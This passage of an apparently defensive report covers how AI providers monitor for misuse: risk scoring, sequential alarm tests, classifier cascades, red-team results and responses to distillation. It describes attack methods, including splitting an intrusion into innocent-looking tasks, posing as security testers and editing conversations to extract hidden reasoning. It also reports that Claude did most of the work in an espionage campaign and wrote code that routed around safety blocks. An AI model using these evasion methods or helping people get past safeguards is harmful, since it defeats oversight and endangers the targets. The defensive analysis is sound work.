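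The researchers hid 50 attacks among ordinary coding and web-browsing conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | One context at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One context at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
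| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The improvement is moderate. To catch 85% of attacks at the higher level of background traffic, the new monitor had to refuse 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with 9% for the ordinary one. Most requests needed only the first score and the cluster search, so about 99% of traffic had negligible extra delay.

A real service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the advantage narrowed in the tests as harmless traffic grew. Even in a test with 27,200 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 of them. The tests also treated security exercises as forbidden. This made the results easy to score, but it is stricter than most providers' rules.

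Six people with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked successive versions of it for two months. They could spread an attack over neighbouring clusters by changing its vocabulary, so the researchers had the monitor search several related clusters instead of one. The monitor also caught repeated attempts to get around the model's safeguards, because people tended to reuse variations of the same trick even when they changed accounts. The researchers conclude that their method helps with distributed misuse but does not solve it, since a determined attacker can still disguise the fragments.

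### The intrusion campaign of September 2025

A real campaign combined several of these problems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Their software divided each intrusion into technical jobs that looked legitimate in isolation, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences.

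Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work, with people approving important decisions. As the provider, Anthropic could observe the pace. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic originally wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) No person could work so fast, but many business systems do, so the pace showed only that the work was automated. The large volume of data going in, compared with the text coming out, suggested more specifically that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader.

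Tool use was a stronger signal. The attackers connected Claude to network scanners, password crackers and software for exploiting databases, most of them freely available tools that professional testers also use. The order in which Claude used them was more informative. It scanned a system, collected passwords, tried them on other systems, and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. A tester has to show that a break-in is possible but rarely needs to search the client's data for valuable secrets.

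The choice of targets was probably the hardest part to explain innocently. Claude worked against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries at the same time. A large testing firm could have clients this varied, but it would also have written permission from each. A provider couldn't tell from the prompts whether that permission existed, but it could ask to see it.

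Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and says it eventually did so because the activity was sustained. SANS, a security-training organisation, reports that this came within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the full extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

Two weeks is quick for an espionage investigation, but the attack moved much faster. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness, exploit it and explore the system behind it, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Extracting and sorting a database took another two to six hours. Detection after two weeks could therefore end the campaign but not prevent the first thefts. To prevent those, a monitor would have had to connect the scanning,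 the passwords and the list of targets within hours.

### Biology research with two possible purposes

More context helps detect misuse when the missing evidence is in other conversations, but it helps much less when a scientist's entire project could serve either medicine or weapons, as in the five biology cases that Anthropic published in September 2026.

One case was the platform that reached Claude through zero-retention services. Another was the grant application by a reseller's customer, who proposed to study how poxviruses disable the immune system. The experiments would have identified a gene whose removal weakens the virus. Knowing the gene could help someone make a safer vaccine virus, but Anthropic notes that it is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve the gene's effect or transfer it elsewhere. The classifier did not block the work.

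A third researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The work could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, or help someone create a dangerous strain. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of research on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones. Anthropic judged that these gave mainly clerical help. Blocking the research on the stronger models reduced the possible harm without requiring a judgement about the researcher's intent.

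The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, some of which have medical uses. One researcher was designing possible painkillers from a collection that also included molecules with paralytic targets. The other was redesigning toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vaguely in progress reports. That request is suspicious, but scientists also withhold details to protect unpublished work. Anthropic's classifier let most of this research through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons.

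Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot allow beneficial work in such areas while preventing harmful work, because it cannot reliably identify intent. The company wants to use signals about the account and the institution behind it, and to offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted-user programmes. In these programmes, the provider checks who users are and why they need the model, then relaxes some restrictions for them. OpenAI has taken a similar approach to cybersecurity. It planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

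Verification would also make monitoring easier. A sudden series of questions about smallpox would stand out if it came from a laboratory that had registered a project on malaria vaccines, but not if it came from an anonymous account. But a trusted account would be more valuable to a thief, and its owner could still misuse it.

Institutional checks can exclude impostors and make people easier to hold responsible, but they cannot establish what a research programme is ultimately for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Checking their credentials would have confirmed that they were real scientists with real employers. The bird flu researcher also worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context.

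### Who can become a trusted user

A programme that relies on institutional signals will tend to favour people at established institutions in approved countries. A professor at a well-known American university can supply an official email address, a safety committee's approval and a list of publications. An independent researcher or a new company may have none of these, even if their project is harmless. A scientist in a country where the provider offers no service cannot apply at all, whatever their purpose.

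The biology cases partly support this objection. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Affiliation with such an institution was therefore a poor indicator of whether a project was dangerous. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions, so it did not have to determine the purpose of the research to ban them.

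For the most dangerous capabilities, Anthropic can reasonably reply that wrongly excluding a scientist delays useful research, while wrongly admitting someone could contribute to a pandemic. A provider may therefore justifiably ask for more evidence than it would from a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet. The scientists in these cases had also concealed their locations, and some had used resellers or false identities. These facts concern their conduct rather than their nationality, although scientists in unsupported countries have more reason to hide where they are because they have no permitted way to use Claude.

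The objection is strongest when a provider uses nationality or prestige in place of evidence about the project. A programme could instead accept approval from a local biosafety committee, a reference from another verified scientist, or a detailed research plan that an outside expert has reviewed. These would give small laboratories and independent researchers a way to qualify, but reviewing them would take longer than checking an email address. They would not help scientists in unsupported countries unless the provider also changed its regional rules.

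## Combining signals and setting the alarm threshold

A provider may know that an account has no verified owner, uses the same prompt template for unrelated tasks and is active day and night. The monitoring team has to combine such signals before it can decide whether to raise an alert, and it can do so with a risk score, a number for how strongly the signals together suggest harmful use. A probability is the most useful risk score because the team can weigh it against the consequences of being wrong.

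### From signals to a probability

Bayes' theorem gives this probability, and it is easiest to apply with odds. If one account in 1,000 is harmful, the odds before anyone looks at the signals are 1 to 999. Each signal then has a likelihood ratio (LR), which is the probability of seeing it from a harmful account divided by the probability of seeing it from a harmless one. If the signals are independent within each group of accounts,

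odds afterwards = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

Suppose 60% of accounts that distil a model run around the clock, compared with 2% of harmless accounts. The likelihood ratio is 60/2 = 30, so seeing this signal raises the odds that an account is harmful from 1:999 to 30:999, a probability of 2.9%. The ratio for an account that doesn't run around the clock is 40/98, or 0.41, which makes it a little less than half as likely to be harmful as before.

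Suppose the same account also reached its subscription's maximum almost immediately, a signal that again occurs in 60% of harmful accounts and 2% of harmless ones. Multiplying again gives odds of 900 to 999, or 47%. But the two signals can have the same innocent cause, such as a coding agent working through a backlog. If half the harmless accounts that show one signal also show the other, 1% of harmless accounts show both. If 50% of harmful accounts show both, the ratio for the pair is 50 rather than 900.

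| How the team treats the signals | Harmful accounts with both | Harmless accounts with both | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As independent | 36% | 0.04% | 900 | 47% |
| As a pair | 50% | 1% | 50 | 4.8% |

The second signal raised the probability only from 2.9% to 4.8%. Treating it as independent of the first made the probability appear to be about 50%, when the account is probably harmless.

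Measuring every combination of signals soon becomes impossible, since 20 yes-or-no signals have more than a million combinations. A team can instead group the signals that share a cause and score each group once. It can also train a statistical model on past cases. The model will tend to give overlapping signals less weight, but training it requires enough confirmed cases of harm.

### Rare harm and false alarms

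In the earlier example of 10,000 accounts, most alerts were wrong because only one account in 1,000 was harmful. The next table uses the same base rate and the same true positive rate of 90%. It covers 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of them harmful, and adds a lower false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
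| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

Catching the remaining 100 harmful accounts would hardly change these shares. With a false positive rate of 1%, even if a detector caught every harmful account, only 9% of the accounts it flagged would be harmful.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. If a detector flagged all 20 and only one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would still leave 58% of alarms correct, but raising the false alarm rate to one in 1,000 would leave only about 2% correct. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems.

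Axelsson also drew on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. By that standard, even the detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would be too noisy. He acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments in computer security, and analysts who review alerts for a living may be more patient than those operators.

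### Errors per request and per account

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests and its errors are independent, an innocent account that makes 1,000 requests has a

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

chance of at least one flag. To bring this down to 1%, the provider would need a rate of about one in 100,000 requests.

The same arithmetic can help with detection. A classifier that catches only 5% of a distiller's requests has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one of 100 requests, again assuming independence. Axelsson calls this the unit of analysis problem, because someone has to decide how much data a detector should examine before it counts as having missed an intrusion.

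Errors are rarely independent, because they depend on the customer's work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested ways of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The activation probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of harmless security questions, such as how a well-known breach worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as the classifier, wrongly flagged 0.3% of the ordinary prompts and 14% of the security questions.

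In an extreme case, the classifier might flag 10% of the requests from security teams, who make up 1% of customers, and none from anyone else. If every customer sends 1,000 requests, the average rate is still 0.1%, but only 1% of innocent accounts receive any flags, and each of those receives about 100. Clustered errors therefore affect fewer customers than the 63% estimate but flag the same ones repeatedly.

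Requiring several flags before raising an alarm reduces false alarms only when the classifier's errors are scattered across accounts. If errors were independent, a rule that required five flags in 1,000 requests would single out about 0.4% of innocent accounts, instead of the 63% flagged at least once. If errors clustered on security teams, the rule would still single out every one of those teams. The provider would have to correct how the classifier treats security work, or compare these customers with one another instead of with everyone else.

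### Waiting for more evidence

Because so many alarms are false, acting on every one takes a lot of resources, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for this problem. A sequential test gives a precise rule for how long to wait. It updates the likelihood ratio after each observation and stops when the evidence is strong enough in either direction.

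Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, applied such a test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, to computers that probe a network for weak points. A scanner has to guess which machines exist, so more of its connection attempts fail. In their main setting, 80% of an honest visitor's attempts succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's. Each failure therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4, and each success divides it by 4. The test stops at one of two thresholds:

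declare a scanner at β/α, and declare the visitor harmless at (1 − β)/(1 − α),

where α is the acceptable false positive rate and β the desired true positive rate. With α at 1% and β at 99%, the thresholds are 99 and 1/99. Three failures in a row give a ratio of 64 and a fourth gives 256, so the test needs at least four attempts. On average, it needs 5.4 to identify a scanner.

A stricter limit on false alarms slows the test. If α is 0.1%, the upper threshold rises to 990, and by the same formula the average rises to about eight attempts. Scanners that behave more like honest visitors also take longer to detect. If 40% of a scanner's attempts succeeded, the average at the original 1% limit would be 11.8 attempts.

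The threshold of 99 doesn't account for the base rate. If one visitor in 1,000 is a scanner, a visitor with a ratio of 99 has only a 9% probability of being one. Even odds require a ratio of 999, which takes at least five failures.

At the larger of the two sites Jung and colleagues studied, the test wrongly identified 33 remote computers as scanners. These false alarms were also clustered, with 29 of the 33 coming from web crawlers or proxies. The researchers also point out that a scanner could alternate between working and dead addresses, so that the ratio moved up and down without reaching a threshold.

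In the simulation, a visitor's later behaviour had no effect once the test had reached a decision. An AI provider has to keep monitoring an account after judging it harmless, because someone may steal the account's key a month later. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test runs continuously to detect such a change.

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use a cumulative sum to detect conversations that lead a model towards a harmful answer in small steps. A classifier gives each turn t a risk score rₜ between 0 and 1, which the system converts to log-odds, Λₜ = ln(rₜ/(1 − rₜ)). The running total is

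Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ), starting from G₀ = 0,

where κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. The system raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold A. The total cannot fall below zero, so a user cannot build up credit with a long run of innocent questions. The following conversation is invented, with κ = −2.9 and A = 5.

| Turn | Risk score | Log-odds | Log-odds minus κ | Running total |
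|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4% | −3.18 | −0.28 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | −2.20 | +0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 5% | −2.94 | −0.04 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 20% | −1.39 | +1.51 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 25% | −1.10 | +1.80 | 3.97 |
| 6 | 30% | −0.85 | +2.05 | 6.02 |

The alarm goes off at turn 6, although no single turn scored above 30%. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but give the user more turns before the alarm.

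In tests on three collections of conversations, SafeDream raised its alarm on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model gave a harmful answer. Five classifiers that judged each turn separately raised theirs slightly after the answer. Yan and colleagues attribute most of the early warning to the component that simulates how the conversation might continue, and say the cumulative sum mainly suppresses false alarms. SafeDream still flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. At those rates, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would get at least 66,000 false alarms daily.

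A cumulative sum also needs adjusting before a team uses it to track accounts over several months. If the system subtracts exactly the average for harmless use, an innocent account's total has no tendency to fall and will eventually drift up to any threshold. This matters little in a ten-turn conversation. For an account with thousands of requests, the team should subtract somewhat more than the average, although weak signs of harm will then add up more slowly.

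Comparing detectors on speed is fair only if they have the same false alarm rate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) makes such a comparison for a different problem, detecting when a model starts hallucinating in an answer. At the same false alarm rate, a learned version of the cumulative sum took 11 to 13 tokens to react, while a simpler detector took 31. The 11 to 13 token figure covers only the hallucinations the learned version caught, so a team would also need to know how many it missed.

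Some sequential tests can limit false alarms without assuming independence. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes one that assumes only that the chance of a flag on a harmless request never exceeds a known value p₀, whatever has happened before. The likelihood ratio then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and never gets better than fair odds. Such a gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, so an alarm set at a ratio of 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely. However, p₀ is hard to choose. If the team bases it on average traffic, the flag rate on a security company's harmless requests will exceed it every day and the guarantee will not apply to that company, but basing it on security companies' traffic will make the test slow for everyone.

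### Cheap screening before expensive judgement

A provider can also reduce false alarms by having a better classifier check flagged exchanges, which is less expensive than running that classifier on all traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) describes a two-stage system that guards against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that reads Claude's activations screens every exchange, and the system passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier that reads both the user's side and Claude's. The first stage can tolerate many false positives because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

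*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares this design with three others. It reports computation as a percentage of that used by the older design, which checked inputs and outputs separately. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
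|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The two-stage systems save compute because little traffic reaches the second stage. In the third system, the small classifier uses a third as much compute as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. In the final system, the probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055. That is about 94% less compute than full screening, and about an eighth as much as the third system uses. The table shows a larger fall, from 150 to 3.5, because the final system also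 has a newer second classifier that uses a third of the compute of the old one. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for its first published system.

Out of a million exchanges, the final system would send about 55,000 to the second stage and refuse about 500. Refusing every exchange the probe flagged would result in about 110 times as many refusals.

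For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's log-odds to 0.45 times the classifier's. Both stages judge the same text, so their scores are not independent evidence, and adding the log-odds without weights would count some of that evidence twice. The weighted average avoids this. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why the combination worked well.

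Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, measured against the 0.38% reported for its first system. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system, in about 198,000 attempts, and found one high-risk vulnerability. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. If the final system were as vulnerable as the oldest one, that many attempts would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The results suggest that the final system is more robust than the oldest one, but they cannot show that it is more robust than the two intermediate ones.

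A cascade cannot catch harmful exchanges that its first stage lets through. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by setting two thresholds for the probe. Their system uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends exchanges with scores in between to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the system made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

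*Cost-Sensitive Modeling*, a paper on intrusion detection, recommends using features that take little computation as often as possible while keeping the desired accuracy. A provider could screen accounts in the same way, checking metadata for every account, comparing prompts only for accounts that look unusual, and having analysts review only the few that still look unusual after that.

The benefit of a second stage depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the first stage catches 95% of the 1,000 harmful accounts and flags 5% of the harmless ones, leaving 950 harmful and about 50,000 harmless accounts. If the second stage keeps 95% of those harmful accounts and 1% of the harmless ones, about 64% of the final alerts are correct. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the first and instead keeps 10% of the harmless ones, the share falls to 15%.

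### What each mistake costs

When a threshold is set at a percentile of harmless scores, as in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, the provider still has to choose the false positive rate. The provider can base that choice on the costs of mistakes and the prior probability of an intrusion, as Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) do when they choose the operating point in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*.

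Let M be the cost of missing a harmful account, F the cost of a false alarm to the customer and provider, and R the cost of reviewing an alert. If p is the probability that the account is harmful, an alert is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F + R, or p > (F + R)/(M + F).

Suppose a miss costs $5,000, a false alarm costs $200, and each review takes an hour of an analyst's time at $100. The threshold is then 300/5,200, or 5.8%. The account that ran around the clock and reached its maximum at once had a true probability of 4.8%, just below the threshold. If the team had treated the two signals as independent, it would have estimated the probability at 47% and raised an alert.

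The team can also compare the total cost of different thresholds. The next table uses the same prices and the same million accounts, with invented detection rates that fall as the threshold rises.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Missed accounts | Wrong alerts | Analyst hours | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 90% | 1% | 100 | 9,990 | 10,890 | $3.59 million |
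| Middle | 70% | 0.1% | 300 | 999 | 1,699 | $1.87 million |
| High | 40% | 0.01% | 600 | 100 | 500 | $3.07 million |

The middle threshold is cheapest here. If a miss cost $50,000, the low threshold would be cheapest, at about $8.1 million compared with $15.4 million for the middle one. Because the cheapest threshold depends on the cost of a miss, a provider should set separate thresholds for weapons work and for copying a writing style. If 100 accounts were harmful instead of 1,000, the high threshold would be cheapest at the original costs. The base rate therefore matters as much as the costs, and the provider usually has to guess both.

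The threshold that otherwise looks best may produce more alerts than the team can review. If the table covers one month and each analyst has 150 hours for reviews, the low threshold needs about 73 analysts and the middle one about 11. A team of 11 using the low threshold would leave most of its alerts unread.

Published weights can show what a developer considers acceptable. Kramár and colleagues give the false positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, the rate of missed attacks a weight of 5, and the false positive rate on harmless security questions a weight of 2. A one-point rise in the ordinary false positive rate therefore counts ten times as much as a one-point rise in the rate of missed attacks. Because harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, however, a single missed attack counts far more than a single ordinary false alarm. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, one missed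 attack would count as much as about 100 ordinary false alarms, and if one in 100,000 were, it would count as much as 10,000. The low weight on security questions is harder to defend from the customer's point of view, because those false alarms repeatedly affect the same people.

### When ordinary use changes

A fixed threshold can stop working when customers change how they use the model. Kramár and colleagues showed how much prompt length matters by testing probes trained on short prompts with prompts that were typically hundreds of thousands of tokens long. One probe's false positive rate on harmless prompts rose from 1.1% to 82%. Another missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones. The false positive rate of the probe they selected rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%.

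Customers who start uploading whole code repositories could therefore overwhelm the reviewers with alerts or make attacks harder to detect, depending on the probe. The extra alerts would be obvious within hours, but the missed attacks might go unnoticed.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that a provider should watch for shifts in conditions with the same kind of sequential alarm it uses for other changes. Xie lists new users, changed prompts, model updates and adversarial use among the possible causes. When the alarm detects a shift, the provider may need to suspend its old calibration and build a new one.

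A monitoring team can anticipate some of these changes and should recalibrate when the company releases a model, replaces a classifier, gains a very large customer or launches a product that attracts a different kind of work. *Cost-Sensitive Modeling* adds that the costs need regular review because a company's assets and security policies change. A new model with stronger biology skills, for instance, raises the cost of a miss even if customers behave as before.

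Between these events, the team can track how often the detector flags requests from accounts the team has good reason to trust. If those accounts send 100,000 requests a day and the expected false positive rate is 0.1%, there should be about 100 flags a day. If errors were independent, a day with more than 130 flags would be very rare. Because real errors cluster by customer, daily counts will probably vary more than that, so the team should base its limit on the variation in past weeks.

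When alerts increase, the team should review a random sample of the new ones before raising the threshold. If a smaller share of them are correct than before, ordinary use has probably changed and the threshold needs adjusting. If the share has held steady or risen, harmful use has probably grown. For example, alerts might double because a distillation campaign has started. Raising the threshold until the number returned to normal would then hide the campaign, and recalibrating on that traffic would make the detector treat the campaign as normal.

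## Responding to an alert

An alert is a reason to look more closely at an account, but the provider still has to decide how to respond. A response is worthwhile when the probability that the account is harmful exceeds F/(B + F), where B is the harm the response would prevent and F is the harm it would do to an innocent customer. This is the same cost comparison that sets the alarm threshold. If slowing an account down would prevent $1,000 of harm from a harmful account but cost an innocent customer $50, it is worthwhile above a probability of about 5%. If a ban would prevent $5,000 of harm but cost an innocent business $20,000, it is worthwhile only above 80%.

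The table lists ten responses, roughly in order of how much access the customer loses, with a reasonable minimum of evidence for each.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Harm to an innocent customer | What the operator learns | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | One unusual signal | Less privacy, if staff read the text | Nothing | Mostly, but staff have read the text |
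| Slow down | Volume far above normal for the plan | Late jobs | Roughly where the limit is | Yes, at once |
| Ask for identity | Several weak signals | Delay; exclusion if papers are lacking | That the account looks suspicious | Access yes, disclosed documents no |
| Restrict models or features | Risk tied to that model or feature | Weaker results, broken software | Which ability the provider guards | Yes |
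| Summarise or withhold reasoning | None, if it applies to everyone | Answers are harder to check | Little | Yes, for future answers |
| Alter answers | Near certainty | Acting on a wrong answer | Nothing at first | No, once someone has used the answer |
| Block a request | A reliable classifier's verdict | Interrupted work | Which wording fails | Yes, on a retry |
| Charge for blocked requests | A classifier with very few errors | A bill for no answer | The same as a block | Yes, by refund |
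| Ban | Several independent signals and human review | Loss of a tool or a business | Which account the provider found | Partly, on appeal |
| Refer to authorities | Signs of a crime or grave danger | An investigation | Usually nothing at first | No |

### Milder responses

Asking users to prove their identity is hardest on people who have few documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic tightened verification for educational, research and start-up accounts. People running a proxy network can buy false documents, but the check still makes each new account more expensive.

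Restricting a model does less damage if the customer can see it happen. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a safety classifier declines a request, a developer can have the system retry it on another Claude model. A security engineer whose harmless question triggers the cyber classifier may then get a weaker answer instead of none, and the response includes the name of the model that answered.

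A provider can also narrow a restriction to the person responsible. Since 20 October 2026, platforms that resell Claude have been able to label each request with the end customer it serves, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer without affecting the platform's other customers. This works only if the platform labels requests honestly, and the operator of a proxy network has no reason to do so.

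Any response that helps an honest customer fix a problem also helps an operator get around the provider's controls. For example, the developers of the research platform that served virologists through zero-retention partners rewrote it to send biology prompts to more permissive models. Before release, they ran a test using prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. Anthropic found that Claude had written much of this code, which the developers presented as a fix for excessive refusals. The blocks had kept Claude from helping with those requests, but they also pushed the most worrying work to models whose providers blocked less.

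### Keeping reasoning out of reach

Some protections apply to everyone, suspected or not, and the most important is withholding reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study of how much the traces matter. OpenAI trained student models either on a teacher model's exact reasoning or on the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that customers normally see.

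Student models trained on the exact reasoning generally did better at cybersecurity after the first round of training. After further training, they were ahead at the largest computing budget tested but behind at smaller ones, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Withholding reasoning traces therefore seems to reduce what a distiller gains, but answers and summaries are still useful for training.

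The customer's software receives Claude's hidden reasoning in encrypted blocks and sends these blocks back with later requests. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to print the reasoning inside it. On several recent models, the system now checks that everything before the block is unchanged. If anything has changed, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to have the block removed instead.

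Anthropic first applied the rule to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where it saw the most distillation-related abuse, and applied it to every account on its newest models. On some models, a block of encrypted reasoning also works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. Anthropic can ignore blocks from accounts that are no longer in good standing, so a ban also makes an operator's stored reasoning less useful.

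Honest developers may have to rebuild their programs, since many programs shorten long conversations by rewriting the early messages or change the available tools partway through. Removing the blocks avoids the error but can greatly increase the number of output tokens, which the developer pays for.

### Who pays for a blocked request

On 24 September 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for some requests that its classifiers block before Claude writes anything. The charge covers biology, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic says it wants to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale, and that it measures few false positives in these categories. It doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, where harmless work can also trigger the classifier.

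The charge for a blocked request is small for someone who probes with short prompts. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so the laboratory that tried more than 12,000 extraction techniques would have paid about $48 if each prompt had 500 tokens and every attempt failed. A developer whose coding agent has a 200,000-token conversation would pay $1.60 for one mistaken block, before any discount for cached text. Requests made with a stolen key are billed to the key's owner.

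KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that an innocent customer may find it hard to accept paying for a block, and that complaint is reasonable. Anthropic warns that a reasoning-extraction block often comes from an instruction to fill in a "reasoning" field before answering, which developers have long used to improve answers. Whether such a block is a false positive depends on how the term is defined, because the classifier may correctly detect that the prompt asks for reasoning even though the developer has no plan to train a model on it.

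A fairer rule would give each account a monthly allowance of free blocked requests, proportional to its normal use, and refund any blocks that support staff later judge to be mistakes. An account that normally sends 100,000 requests a month could have 100 free blocks. An account whose requests are nearly all blocked would use up its allowance almost immediately.

### One account at a time or the whole network

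A provider that bans each account as soon as it is detected limits what that account can collect, but also shows the operator which accounts the provider can recognise. Waiting to ban the whole network at once avoids this, but the operator keeps collecting in the meantime.

Alibaba's campaign shows the drawbacks of both banning accounts immediately and waiting to find the rest. When Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second. Banning both pools together might have stopped them for longer, but at the campaign's average rate, waiting a week to map the second pool would have allowed another 11 million exchanges.

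Whether to ban each pool at once or map the whole network first depends on how quickly the operator recovers. Suppose the provider needs three days to find each new pool, and banning it stops the campaign for one day. The campaign is then down for one day in four. If mapping the whole network takes seven days and removing it stops the campaign for 14, the campaign is down for 14 days in every 21, or two-thirds of the time. But if the operator returns after only two days, the campaign is down for two days in nine, or 22% of the time, which is slightly worse than banning each pool at once.

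The research platform's operator returned within days, even though Anthropic had also worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed its traffic. Within weeks, the platform's developers were using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. Waiting in order to remove a network is therefore worthwhile only if the provider can also close the operator's routes back, such as the partners still serving the platform's users.

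Waiting to act is hard to justify when someone is being harmed, such as when an attacker is inside a company's network or a thief is running up charges on a stolen key. In a distillation case, the provider can make the traffic less useful to the operator while it traces the accounts involved, for example by putting a shared usage limit on the accounts it has linked. Anthropic now sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after an operation starts, according to KultureGeek.

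### Anthropic's results from October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that new methods have reduced the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic controls how reasoning moves between accounts, blocks extraction attempts with a two-stage classifier, and restricts persistent abusers through bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests.

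The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. Anthropic counts these tokens on its own platform, so the estimate does not cover copying from other providers or transcripts bought from resellers. It also does not show how much distillers still learn from final answers. A company can count only the extraction it recognises, so the reduction would look larger than it is if a campaign had found a new way to hide.

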